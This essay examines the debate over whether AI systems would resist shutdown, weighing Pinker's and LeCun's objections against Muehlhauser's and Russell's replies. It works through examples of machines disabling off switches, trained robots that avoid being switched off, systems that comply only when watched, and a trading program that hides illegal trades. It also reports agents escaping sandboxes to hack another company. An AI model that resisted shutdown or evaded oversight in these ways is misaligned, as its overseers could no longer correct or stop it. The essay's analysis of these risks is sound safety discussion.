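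He added that it was "telling" how few of the prophets considered that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. This is a fair criticism of people who assume that an intelligent machine would behave like a warlord. It does not address the concern that a machine might resist shutdown in order to finish a job, because that concern does not depend on the machine's temperament. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, had also commented in the 2014 exchange. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Shermer (2017) repeated both remarks as grounds for thinking that many doomsday scenarios rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence.

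### MIRI's reply to Pinker and Kelly

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, answered within days in a MIRI post. He agreed with Pinker about the orthogonality thesis, and agreed that it would be anthropomorphic to expect a superhuman AI to behave like a despot. But he denied that this made such an AI safe, because taking over the world would be "a really good idea" for almost any goal it might have, even one as harmless as Bostrom's example of calculating pi.

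Muehlhauser had found the gap in Pinker's argument. A creature with no inherited motive for something may still acquire one by working out that the thing is useful. People have no evolved instinct to obtain a driving licence, but they study for the test because they want to get to work. By Pinker's own definition, intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal. Staying switched on is a means to most goals, so a more intelligent machine is more likely to work out that it should stay on.

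However, Muehlhauser claimed much more than this reply needed. A machine could have a reason to keep running without having a reason to conquer the world. Conquest serves a machine's goal only if the machine has a good chance of success and no easier way to achieve that goal, and a failed attempt might well get it destroyed. Muehlhauser was assuming superhuman ability, which makes success more likely, but a 2014 reader who doubted that assumption could have rejected his conclusion about world domination and still accepted his point about staying on. He also mentioned two objections that he did not answer in the post: that a machine's goal might not be to maximise anything, and that a really intelligent machine would realise its makers hadn't meant it to wipe them out. He referred readers to the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence* for both. Pinker later emphasised the second objection.

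Muehlhauser also replied to Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine. Kelly had described the "usual scary scenario", in which an AI rewrites itself so that outsiders can't alter it. He wrote that people assumed this would be a selfish move, but that it was unclear how being unalterable would benefit an AI.

Kelly has a point if "unalterable" means that nothing in the program can change. A chess robot that nobody could alter would keep its present search method for ever and lose to robots whose engineers kept improving them. But the scenario is about changing the goal. Suppose an engineer wants to turn the robot into a draughts player. The new robot might be very good at draughts and content with the change, but it would win no more games of chess, and the present robot judges the plan by how many games of chess will be won. It therefore has a reason to welcome a better search method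 and to resist the switch to draughts. Muehlhauser made the general argument by quoting Bostrom, who held that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. He allowed an exception for an agent that strongly trusts whoever is making the change and expects that person to do it better than it could, though he did not think a superhuman AI would trust humans that much. The robot does not have to be selfish to resist, since a machine whose only goal was to cure malaria would have the same reason to object to being given a different one.

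Muehlhauser conceded at the start of his post that some participants "may be responding to arguments they've heard from others", and said he would answer based on the arguments that MIRI and Bostrom's institute typically made. He also thought the participants had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*. He seems to have been right about Pinker, whose comment closely fits the newspaper version of the warning. But people who worried about AI had themselves given grounds for the picture Pinker attacked, because they often pointed out that humans had wiped out less intelligent animals. A critic can reply that humans and dodos were both products of natural selection, so writers would do better to make the instrumental argument without this comparison.

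### Russell's reply and the variables left out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, commented after Muehlhauser. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) opened with an example from nuclear physics. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of useful atomic energy as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. Russell offered this in reply to Brooks's "centuries", but admitted that it proved nothing about AI. He said that many of the contributors were responding to unconvincing arguments, such as those about the spontaneous emergence of evil intent, and ignoring the more substantial ones from Omohundro and Bostrom.

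Russell was mainly concerned about machines that are very good at making decisions, meaning decisions with high expected utility under the function their designer specified. He saw two problems. The function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire physical and computational resources, because these help it succeed in its assigned task. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, put the passage on its website as a description of its own position, so sceptics could find a short statement of the concern there. A 2016 survey presented Russell's text to AI researchers.

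The second problem is serious mainly because of the first. If a machine's goals matched ours completely, it would let us switch it off whenever we had good reason to. But a machine whose goals are slightly wrong has a reason to keep running just when people have noticed the mistake and want to stop it.

Russell explained how a slightly wrong goal can do great damage. If a system is optimising something that depends on *n* variables, but its objective function includes only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. This may be disastrous if people care about one of those variables. He compared it to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get exactly what they ask for.

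An example with three variables shows the effect. An irrigation system divides 100 units of water a day between a wheat field, an orchard and a river. Its objective function is the total harvest, √*x* + √*y*, where *x* is the water for the wheat and *y* the water for the orchard. The square roots mean that each extra unit of water helps a crop less than the one before. Here *n* is 3 and *k* is 2, because the objective leaves out the river. The harvest is largest, at about 14.1, when each crop gets 50 units and the river gets none. Leaving one unit in the river would reduce the harvest by only half of one per cent, but the system won't do it, because water in the river adds nothing to the objective. If the designers add a term for the river, even with half the weight of a crop, the best plan leaves about 11 units in the river.

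The river runs dry because the system can use its water to grow wheat. The system has no such reason to repaint the pump house, although the objective does not mention paint either. So whether Russell's "often" applies depends on how the omitted variables are connected to the ones in the objective. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, called his remark "not immediately obvious", though likely true where the system is maximising or minimising one of the *k* variables. It also described how a modest objective can go wrong. Suppose a system loses (*v* − 15)² points whenever some quantity *v* strays from its normal value of 15. The average loss depends on how much *v* varies as well as on its average value, so a system that already keeps the average at 15 can still improve its score by removing whatever makes *v* fluctuate. In an uncertain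 world, the post argued, this gives the system an incentive to take control of its surroundings.

An off switch can be one of the variables that the objective leaves out. If a fisherman downstream can turn off the irrigation system, whether his switch works affects the harvest, because the wheat gets no water from the system while it is off. If the system can predict this and can disable the switch, its objective gives it a reason to do so. It needs no built-in survival instinct, and it needs to take account of the fisherman only as something that affects the wheat.

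Russell proposed changing the aim of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this to nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is a normal part of the research. He saw "cause for optimism" if the field accepted the new aim.

### Pinker's later rejoinders

Pinker returned to the subject several times. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, he defended including Russell in a list of AI researchers who dismissed the existential threat. Pinker acknowledged that Russell had worried about badly designed systems, but wrote that Russell had given five ways people would manage the risk in the same article. Pinker took these as reasons to think the fears were ill-conceived in the first place, but having ways to manage a risk does not show that the risk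 isn't real.

Pinker gave his best written answer the same year in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He separated the fear that machines will want to subjugate us from what he called the "newer" threat, in which a machine pursues a goal we gave it regardless of the side effects. He repeated the evolutionary argument against the first, writing that in humans reasoning comes bundled with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources". Dominating rivals may well be peculiar to social animals, but Omohundro had derived amassing resources from having any goal at all, so Pinker needed a separate argument to attribute it to evolution.

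Pinker argued that the scenarios behind the second fear refute themselves. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He argued that this would require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. Pinker wrote that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", as is working out what a speaker intends, rather than an extra that engineers might forget to install.

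This reply is much better than the one about alpha males because it is about the machine Russell described. But it conflicts with Pinker's own second premise, that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that is true, a machine could understand that the engineers didn't want a flood and still care only about the water level. Understanding an intention helps people only if the machine also has the goal of carrying it out. Engineers might manage to build in that goal, and a smarter machine would then be more obliging, but the goal would not come automatically with intelligence.

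Pinker answered the survival argument most directly in a conversation with Russell, which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). He rejected as fallacious the argument that a system can't achieve its goal if it doesn't exist and must therefore maximise its own survival "at all costs". He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that engineers could program a phone to whine like a child as its battery ran down, but nobody would buy it. He also gave the example of a honeybee, which dies when it stings because it is defending the colony and not itself.

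The iPhone does not predict what will happen to it, so it is no better evidence about a machine that plans than an ordinary chess program is. The remark about the whining phone suggests that customers would keep such behaviour out of the market. They would certainly return a phone that annoyed them, but many people have bought a robot vacuum cleaner that drives itself back to its charger, and they like that it does this because the floor gets cleaned. Customers may well accept self-preservation when it helps with the job, at least until it gets in their way.

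The bee is a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed system tries to survive at all costs. It also counts against Russell's 2014 wording, since he had written that "any" sufficiently capable system would prefer to continue. It doesn't contradict Bostrom, who claimed only that agents with many different goals would care about their survival to some degree. If survival is a means to an end, an agent should give it up when the end requires it, as the bee does when it stings. Pinker's example therefore fits the instrumental view quite well, although he offered it as a refutation.

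The two men then argued about whether anyone would build a machine with a single goal. Pinker pointed out that even a car has more than one, since engineers add brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler to something meant to go from A to B. He agreed that a super-optimiser with one goal would be a menace, but said it would also be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell replied that the number of goals was irrelevant, because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures. He argued that an objective with a thousand terms might still omit a million things people care about. His example was the colour of the sky, which nobody lists among human values, though many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He said he knew of no serious thinker who worried about a will to dominance, and he cited Omohundro for the point that a super-optimiser with any finite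 list of goals would try to gain resources.

Extra goals reduce a machine's reason to resist being turned off only if one of them favours stopping. A machine with fifty goals can't pursue any of them while it is off, so it may have as much reason to stay on as a machine with one. A car is safe to own partly because turning the key stops the engine, and no part of the car decides whether to stop or continue the journey. Pinker's comparison is reassuring about AI to the extent that engineers can give a planning machine an equally dependable off switch.

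Pinker trusted engineers to test a machine thoroughly before giving it control of anything. Russell was less confident, and pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an error in its arithmetic circuits. Pinker used this point to support his own view, arguing that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything a machine might do, it is also too complicated for the machine to foresee how people will respond, so it would not be able to outwit them as easily as the stories suppose. This is a good objection to scenarios in which a machine's plans never go wrong, though a machine would still have a reason to resist when it was likely to succeed.

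In a later debate with the computer scientist Aaronson, Pinker still wrote of people who imagine that a tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Some readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on LessWrong wondered whether he had ever come across instrumental convergence. He had stated its central argument to Russell in his own words, so he knew of it and thought it wrong. He did not soften his view afterwards, and Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that discussions of the AI threat are "unmoored from evolutionary biology". In 2020, however, he had accepted that Russell's worry would apply to a system that ranks possible futures and is allowed to pursue them by any means. He argued that nobody should give such a system power and that engineers should build tools for specific problems instead.

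## Yann LeCun's argument that survival instincts must be built in

Unlike Pinker, who is a psychologist, LeCun builds learning machines. He developed some of the first convolutional networks, whose structure is partly inspired by the visual cortex and which became the dominant method of image recognition after 2012. He joined Facebook in 2013 to set up its AI laboratory. On 15 May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* came out, he answered questions from the public on Reddit. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* contains excerpts from the session.

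A Reddit user asked LeCun whether Yudkowsky's work on "friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe for people, was premature. LeCun replied that researchers were "still very, very far" from machines intelligent enough to pose an existential risk, so they had time to think. But he added that people had to take the problem "very seriously", as they had with biotechnology and nuclear technology. In another answer he said that AI would arrive gradually and be about as disruptive as indoor plumbing, vaccines or the internet. He was making a claim about timing. He did not mention evolution in either answer, or suggest that an intelligent machine would have no motive to do harm.

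### The argument in 2016

By early 2016 LeCun had added a reason that did not depend on timing. He held that year's chair in computer science at the Collège de France, a public research institution in Paris. His inaugural lecture was on 4 February, according to a Collège de France press file (2016). In a text for the chair, *Les Enjeux de la Recherche en Intelligence Artificielle* ("The Challenges of Research in Artificial Intelligence"), he asked what the intelligent machines of the future would be like. He thought people found it hard to imagine an intelligent being without human virtues and faults because humans are the only example they know.

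LeCun wrote that evolution engraved drives and instincts in human brains. People try to preserve themselves and can become violent when threatened. They want access to resources so as not to starve, which can make them jealous, and they seek company because they are social animals. He argued that intelligent machines will have no reason to have these drives, and would have them only if their designers "les construisent explicitement" (build them explicitly).

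He repeated the argument in a Quora session in mid-2016. In City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*, he calls the fear of AI "a complete fallacy" that comes from having met intelligence only in other people. He said that the will to dominate is human, that only some humans have it, and that machines would show violence or jealousy only if somebody explicitly gave them those traits. He said people would have to be "very stupid" to let a catastrophe happen, though he did not call one impossible. In a Facebook post that February, which Muehlhauser quoted, he had said any such outcome would result from "many stupid engineering mistakes."

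LeCun also wrote on Quora that if somebody did build a dangerous AI, engineers could build a second one with explicit instructions to destroy it. Given equal computing resources, he expected the second AI to win, just as a tiger, a shark or a virus can kill a more intelligent human. These examples do show that a specialist can beat a more intelligent opponent, but people have also used planning to wipe out tigers across most of their former range. LeCun's condition of equal resources is a more serious weakness, because Omohundro had argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal would try to get more than its share.

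LeCun was still making the evolutionary argument in 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for *Scientific American*. The article appeared under a summary saying that AI "never needed to evolve" and so had not developed a survival instinct.

### The premises

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. People seek survival and resources, and fight when threatened, because natural selection gave them drives to do so.
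2. Machines will not go through a comparable process of selection.
3. A machine that has not inherited a motive can have it only if its designers explicitly build it in.
4. So machines will not seek survival or resources unless their designers build in those motives.

Few people worried about AI would dispute that human drives evolved, and Bostrom had said much the same in 2012. Some of LeCun's details are slightly imprecise, but this doesn't affect his conclusion. Biologists no longer place instincts in a separate "reptilian" part of the brain, and they mostly explain drives by how they benefit individuals and their genes, not by "the survival of the species".

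However, people also have practical reasons to stay alive. A climber who has lost all fear of heights still ties herself to the rope, because she wants to reach the top. In most people the evolved fear and the practical reason lead to the same behaviour, so observing them cannot show how they would behave without the fear. LeCun's own sentence about resources also involves both kinds of motive. He wrote that people want resources *in order* not to starve, which makes the resources a means to an end.

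LeCun later gave better evidence about dominance than about survival. In a 2023 interview with TIME, he said that the people who want to be leaders are mostly not the most intelligent. He tied the desire to dominate to social species with hierarchies, and said that orangutans, which are smart but not social, have no desire to dominate anybody. The example is somewhat weaker than he suggested, because adult male orangutans fight each other over females. But even a peaceful orangutan will run from a fire and look for fruit. A species can lack any desire for rank and still protect itself and gather what it needs, the two behaviours that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted in machines.

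The same distinction holds among people. LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion the following March. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he had realised that he could raise enough money "to keep this going". He needed the money for his research, so a lust for power isn't needed to explain why he sought it. The money is a means to satisfying his interest in research, even if that interest can be traced back to evolved curiosity.

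### Whether machines undergo selection

The premise that machines will not undergo comparable selection is correct if "comparable" means the kind that produced fear of predators. Chess programs do not starve or reproduce, and they have never been selected for fleeing danger.

Developers do select among machines, however. They train many versions of a system, keep the ones that do best, and build the next version from those. Selection also happens during training. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun described how people rate the outputs of a language model, a program trained to predict text, and the model's parameters then shift to give higher scores to the good ones. This step makes the model's answers more acceptable to users.

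Selection by raters resembles dog breeding more than natural selection, because people decide what counts as success. This seems to support LeCun's argument, since breeders have produced many obliging dogs, and a company that sells assistants would discard disobedient ones. But the company can select only on behaviour it observes. A system that complies only when somebody is checking would score as well as one that always complies, so selection would not favour either.

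Language models also learn from text by people who want to live, so they may acquire traces of evolved drives without having evolved themselves. LeCun could accept all these qualifications and still say that nobody is breeding machines for survival.

### Where a motive can come from

LeCun's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a motive must be inherited or explicitly built in. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine could instead acquire a motive by working out what its goal requires. This thesis is compatible with everything LeCun says about reptiles, rank and jealousy.

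LeCun's claim is much more plausible if it is only about final goals. If an engineer leaves survival out of a cleaning robot's objective function, the robot probably won't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom had already granted this. To reassure someone who has read Bostrom, the claim would also have to cover instrumental goals. In the French text, LeCun assumes that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to preserve itself, but he gives no argument for this.

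In the same text, LeCun comes close to the missing step when he lists the abilities that machines still lacked. They could not yet learn to remember, reason, predict and plan in a general way, and much of the work at Facebook and DeepMind aimed to change this. A machine without these abilities could not work out that staying on would help it. His conclusion was therefore reasonable for the machines of 2016, but this reason for it would no longer apply if his research succeeded.

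A later passage, apparently LeCun's, which a commenter quotes in the LessWrong discussion *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, goes further by addressing indifferent machines as well as malevolent ones. It rejects as "preposterous" the idea that intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over, dominate people or "just destroy humanity through negligence", because they "would have to be specifically designed to do so". But negligence is a failure to take care, which can happen without anyone designing it, just as a bridge can fall because no one calculated the effect of the wind.

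### Training and the word "explicitly"

LeCun had an unusual reason to be careful with the phrase "build explicitly", because he had spent much of his career showing that engineers should not build things explicitly. Earlier in the French text he explained that older AI programs consisted of hand-written rules, and that this approach had failed even for apparently simple tasks. He called it "virtually impossible" to write a program that recognises objects reliably in all situations. Learning systems instead learn the task from examples. On Reddit he had described a historical trend towards methods that rely more on learning as data increases, a remark FastML included under "The future".

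LeCun's best example comes from image recognition. Engineers used to write a "feature extractor" by hand, a program that turned the pixels of an image into a list of simple patterns. A deep network learns to do this during training. The early layers come to detect edges, and later layers combine the edges into motifs, parts of objects and whole objects. The network learns to detect edges without being programmed to, because edges help distinguish a dog from a chair. They also help in recognizing cars, tumours and handwriting, so networks trained for very different tasks tend to acquire similar detectors.

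The edge detector example shows that training can produce something useful for many tasks without anyone designing it, although an edge detector is not a motive. Instrumental convergence is a similar claim about behaviour, so LeCun could not rule it out just by pointing out that designers had not built the behaviour in.

Training might produce a habit of self-protection. Suppose engineers give a cleaning robot one point for each of the ten rooms it cleans, and write no rule about being switched off. In one training run out of five, someone in the main corridor switches it off after four rooms. A robot that uses the corridor earns 10 points in four runs and 4 in the fifth, an average of 8.8. If it takes a back route, it meets nobody and loses only half a point to the longer journey, so it averages 9.5. As long as the robot sometimes tries the back route, training by reward will make it take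 that route more often.

This robot has a habit that happens to keep it running, but it didn't reason its way to that habit and would do nothing to stop an engineer from disabling it. Experiments are needed to determine whether training gives real systems a more general tendency to keep themselves running.

LeCun had a possible answer in his account of how machines would learn. He compared intelligence to a chocolate cake. The cake itself is unsupervised learning, which people and animals do by observing the world. Learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is only the cherry. A machine that learns about gravity by watching objects fall does not gain a reason to do anything. If LeCun is right, a machine will get most of its knowledge from observation and only a little of its behaviour from rewards, so a habit like the robot's will have fewer chances to develop.

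He could also say that engineers choose the objective and the examples, and can test the result and retrain it, so they might notice the detour and penalise it. But the robot would then lack the habit because somebody had looked for it and trained it away. According to the French text, the drives would be missing unless somebody added them.

### Machines with fears and moral values

In the paragraph after his argument about evolved drives, LeCun predicted that future intelligent machines would have feelings, pleasures, fears and moral values. He expected these values to combine programmed behaviours, instincts and drives with learned behaviours. He added that once people could think about designing truly intelligent machines, perhaps in a few decades, they would have to work out how to align the machines' values with human moral values.

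This passage shows that LeCun expected machines to have drives of some kind, although he is known for saying that they have none. He described the problem of value alignment in almost the same words as Russell. In early 2016 the two men disagreed mainly about how hard the problem was and when anyone would need to solve it.

The passage also weakens LeCun's earlier claim, because if a machine learns some of its values, its designers have not explicitly built all of them. He did not say what the machines would be afraid of, either. An engineer could give an expensive robot a fear of damage to keep it from falling downstairs, without thinking about off switches. The robot might then treat being switched off as a kind of damage. LeCun did allow for instincts that designers install on purpose, but this one would affect more of the robot's behavior than they intended.

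LeCun thought such problems were in the distant future because machines would lack autonomy until then. He wrote that they would be intelligent but unable to define their own goals and motivations, and that a car's computer would stick to driving the car safely. He gave a similar timescale in April 2017 in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Castellanos, 2017). But the instrumental argument also applies to machines that don't choose their own final goals. The chess robot chooses only the means to the goal its makers gave it.

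LeCun also dismissed a Terminator scenario because he expected progress to be gradual and open. He thought no organisation was powerful enough to solve intelligence alone, so no isolated group would suddenly produce such a machine. These reasons do not depend on evolution. They suggest people would get some warning, which would be valuable even if Omohundro was right about motives.

### Hardwired drives

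By 2023 LeCun was arguing more that engineers would give machines good drives than that machines would have no dangerous ones. He told TIME that engineers should hard-wire a system's objectives so that, "by construction", it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thought designing the guardrails would be somewhat like designing laws for people, and easier than others had claimed. He answered fears that the first superintelligent system would have to be perfect by saying that nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested jet in 1960, and that airliners became safe through decades of engineering. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process.

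LeCun applied the idea to dominance in remarks that Futurism reported. He said that evolution had given humans drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants would "simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". This is a promise about what engineers will do, and it does not follow from the fact that machines did not evolve. The promise would be worth keeping even if machines turned out to have their own reasons to resist.

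He explained the design again in August 2025, in response to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Hinton had proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" to counter a tendency to "get more control" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. His post, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, describes "objective-driven AI", which could take only actions that work towards the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails, and called these hardwired objectives the AI equivalent of instincts or drives.

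In the abstract for a later lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun described how such a system would choose its actions. A world model, a learned model of how the world responds to actions, predicts the consequences of possible actions. The system then plans a sequence of actions that optimises a set of objectives, including the guardrails. In simplified form, if *s*(*a*) is the outcome predicted for plan *a*, the system looks for the plan that minimises the task cost *T*(*s*(*a*)) among the plans whose predicted outcomes satisfy every guardrail.

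This largely answers the worry about training, because people would write the objectives by hand and the system would learn mainly how the world works. But it does so by making the system more like Omohundro's chess robot, which also plans towards a goal. A machine limited to actions that serve its objective could still guard its off switch if doing so served that objective, and only a guardrail can rule that out.

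The guardrail would also have to cover the right behavior. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives one of LeCun's low-level examples, a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. A robot cook could obey this rule and still lock the kitchen door to keep people from interrupting its cooking. The rule that would stop it, submission to humans, is much harder to write down than a rule about knives. For instance, the designers would have to decide whom the robot obeys when two people disagree, and whether it may make sure nobody is around to give an order.

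LeCun's own comparison with parents shows that a drive can have effects beyond its purpose. He wrote that evolution gave people instincts to care for their offspring, and that as a side effect people and many other species are inclined to protect other creatures too. That side effect is pleasant, but nothing guarantees that the side effects of the objectives engineers give an AI will be.

### LeCun's position in 2026

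In the *Dædalus* interview, published in early 2026, LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He expected AI to work like a staff of research assistants, and said that even if the assistants were better than people at solving problems, "we will still be their boss". He reasoned that people use these tools to help themselves and so will keep telling them what to work on. This argument describes what people will want from the machines, and it would reassure Omohundro only if the machines also accepted an order to stop.

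LeCun spent much of that year arguing that other companies' language models were the wrong kind of system to fear. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports that he called them "very limited" at the Paris university Sciences Po on 16 September and said they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just called for developers to slow down. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, 박 (2026) writes that LeCun told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He also returned to his jet comparison, saying that with suitable standards, developing AI was safer than building a jet.

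In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported for *Fortune* that LeCun had "zero concerns" about this and similar cases and thought them "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes they were supposed to be in, sealed environments for running untrusted software, were "leaky and horribly designed".

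He is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack, and the agents showed no sign of an instinct to dominate. But OpenAI had not meant its agents to leave their sandboxes. If they were pursuing their assigned task, they broke into another company's systems as a means to complete it, as one would expect from the instrumental argument. The case concerns access to computers rather than survival, so it supports only part of Omohundro's prediction.

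LeCun wants to replace such systems with something more capable. Observer reported that at a conference in Paris in June, he said he hoped AMI Labs would build systems that "can anticipate the outcome of their own actions" and plan, perhaps reaching human intelligence. In Seoul he said that robots should be able to do things nobody had trained them to do. Such a robot would be very useful, but the fact that its designers hadn't planned a behaviour would no longer be evidence that the robot would never show it.

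## LeCun's answers to the trading program and the coffee robot

LeCun's evolutionary argument did not address the possibility that a machine might protect itself as a means to some other end. People raised this possibility four times between 2016 and 2019, either to him or in arguments against him. The first time, he was still describing a malevolent machine. By the fourth, he no longer denied that a machine could have such a motive, but argued that competent engineers would keep it from doing harm.

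### The Facebook post of February 2016

In February 2016, LeCun posted some remarks about AI takeover on Facebook, between mock computer tags that labelled them "not being really serious". Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted and answered the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun compared building Terminator-style robots to building a car with no seat belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. To take over the world, he wrote, an AGI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". He also suggested building a second AI to destroy the first, an early version of the proposal he later made on Quora. The second AI would be narrow, or specialised in one job, and would put all its power into the fight, while the AGI would have to use some of its power to take over the world.

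Muehlhauser, by then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumed LeCun was joking only about the duel between the two AIs. He agreed with LeCun that any danger was probably decades away, but pointed out that he and Bostrom had always said so, whereas LeCun wrote as if he were contradicting someone. He also said the concern was about instrumental goals that harm people incidentally, and quoted Russell's passage on the variables that an objective function leaves out. He said he knew of nobody who was concerned about malevolent AI.

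This was a fair description of Bostrom's position, though others on the worried side, including Yampolskiy, did use the word "malevolent". Muehlhauser could also have questioned LeCun's car comparison. The car's engine can't be turned off because its designers left out any way to do it, which an inspector would notice at once. Omohundro's chess robot has a working off switch, but the robot foresees that people will reach for it and stops them. An inspector who checked only that the switch was there would pass the robot as safe.

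LeCun's duel depends on attack being no harder than defence. In computing it is often much harder, since an ordinary phone can encrypt a file that a supercomputer cannot decrypt. In a comment under Muehlhauser's reply, Erfan Noury thought that narrow AI might itself be a great threat and easier to create than AGI. A program that specialises in destroying other computer systems seems a good example.

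### "It can't fetch the coffee if it's dead"

Russell criticised LeCun by name in a *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd in spring 2017. According to the article, LeCun had told the BBC that there would be no Terminator, because robots would not have human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. Russell called this "simply and mathematically false". If you tell a machine to fetch the coffee, he said, "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself. He said the machine would kill anybody who threatened it on the way, because it has to counter any risk to the coffee. He added that people had explained this to LeCun in very simple terms. LeCun later copied the passage into a Facebook discussion and complained that Russell had called him stupid.

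In the 2015 BBC interview, *Intelligent Machines*, LeCun said in slightly different words that there was "absolutely no reason to build robots that have the same kind of drives" as people. This is a claim about what engineers have reason to do, and Russell could have agreed with it. Russell was attacking the further claim that a machine will not protect itself unless somebody builds in a drive to do so. LeCun made that claim elsewhere, for instance in Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, where he said there was no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy.

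In the BBC interview, as in his French text on resources, LeCun mixed drives with means to an end. He said that the need for food "leads into the need to have access to power", and then described both needs as programmed into the brain. But if the need for power can follow from the need for food, it can also follow from other needs. A robot that needs electricity and spare parts to do its job might seek control over them for the same reason.

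LeCun also told Business Insider that AIs will most likely have emotions, which he explained partly as the anticipation of rewards. By that explanation, a robot that anticipates a reward for delivering coffee could feel something like fear when someone reaches for its off switch.

Russell repeated his argument in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, where he quoted LeCun's remark about self-preservation instincts and jealousy next to Pinker's about alpha males. He replied that it doesn't matter whether engineers build such desires in, since the machine will have them anyway "as subgoals of any objective we do build in". "Any" is too strong, as it was in his 2014 comment, but a robot sent to fetch coffee does have to keep running to fetch it.

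### The trading program

In April 2017, LeCun was still mostly answering questions about malicious machines. Castellanos reported that month that LeCun thought human-level AI was decades away and the release of "nefarious robots" even less likely. A journalist then asked him about a machine that was not malicious.

Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* records the conversation, which took place backstage at an AI conference. LeCun had just given the audience his usual argument that people who fear a takeover attribute human failings to computers. The interviewer asked about a hedge fund's trading program that is assigned to maximise returns and calculates that the best way is to buy a large amount of food, then destroy the rest of the world's supply. This would be consistent with the program's task, but its programmer would not have foreseen it.

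LeCun answered that society has many checks and balances "to prevent evil from having infinite power". He did not say that the program would lack a motive. Most companies, he said, are neither good nor evil but maximise profits, and rules and laws keep the economy from getting out of control. He expected the same to be true of AI. He also said that engineers would take time to learn how to make AI systems reliable, as they had with aeroplanes, and mentioned a forum he had helped to found in which companies and civil-liberties groups discussed how to deploy AI safely.

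LeCun's reassurance about evolution concerned what machines will want, while this one concerns what people will let them do. By making the comparison with companies, he also concedes that something can be dangerous without any ill will. A Gizmodo writer replied the next day that harming people is sometimes very profitable, which is why the United States has agencies to protect the environment and to check food and drugs, and complained that the government was dismantling them.

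Laws restrain a profit-maximiser by making illegal actions less profitable. Suppose an illegal trade would earn the fund $100 million and regulators detect half of such trades. A program that maximises returns after fines will avoid the trade only if the fine is above $200 million. If the program can halve its chance of detection, the fine has to be above $400 million. The law therefore gives the program a reason to hide illegal trades as well as a reason to avoid them, and a more capable program will be better at hiding them.

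In human companies, employees also have their own reasons to obey the law. A trader may refuse to starve people because the idea horrifies him, and a manager may stop a scheme because she fears prison. The program has neither reason. Its managers do, and they could halt it if they noticed in time, so LeCun's checks depend on people being able to switch the program off. The interviewer did not ask whether the program would prevent them from doing so.

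### The thread of September 2019

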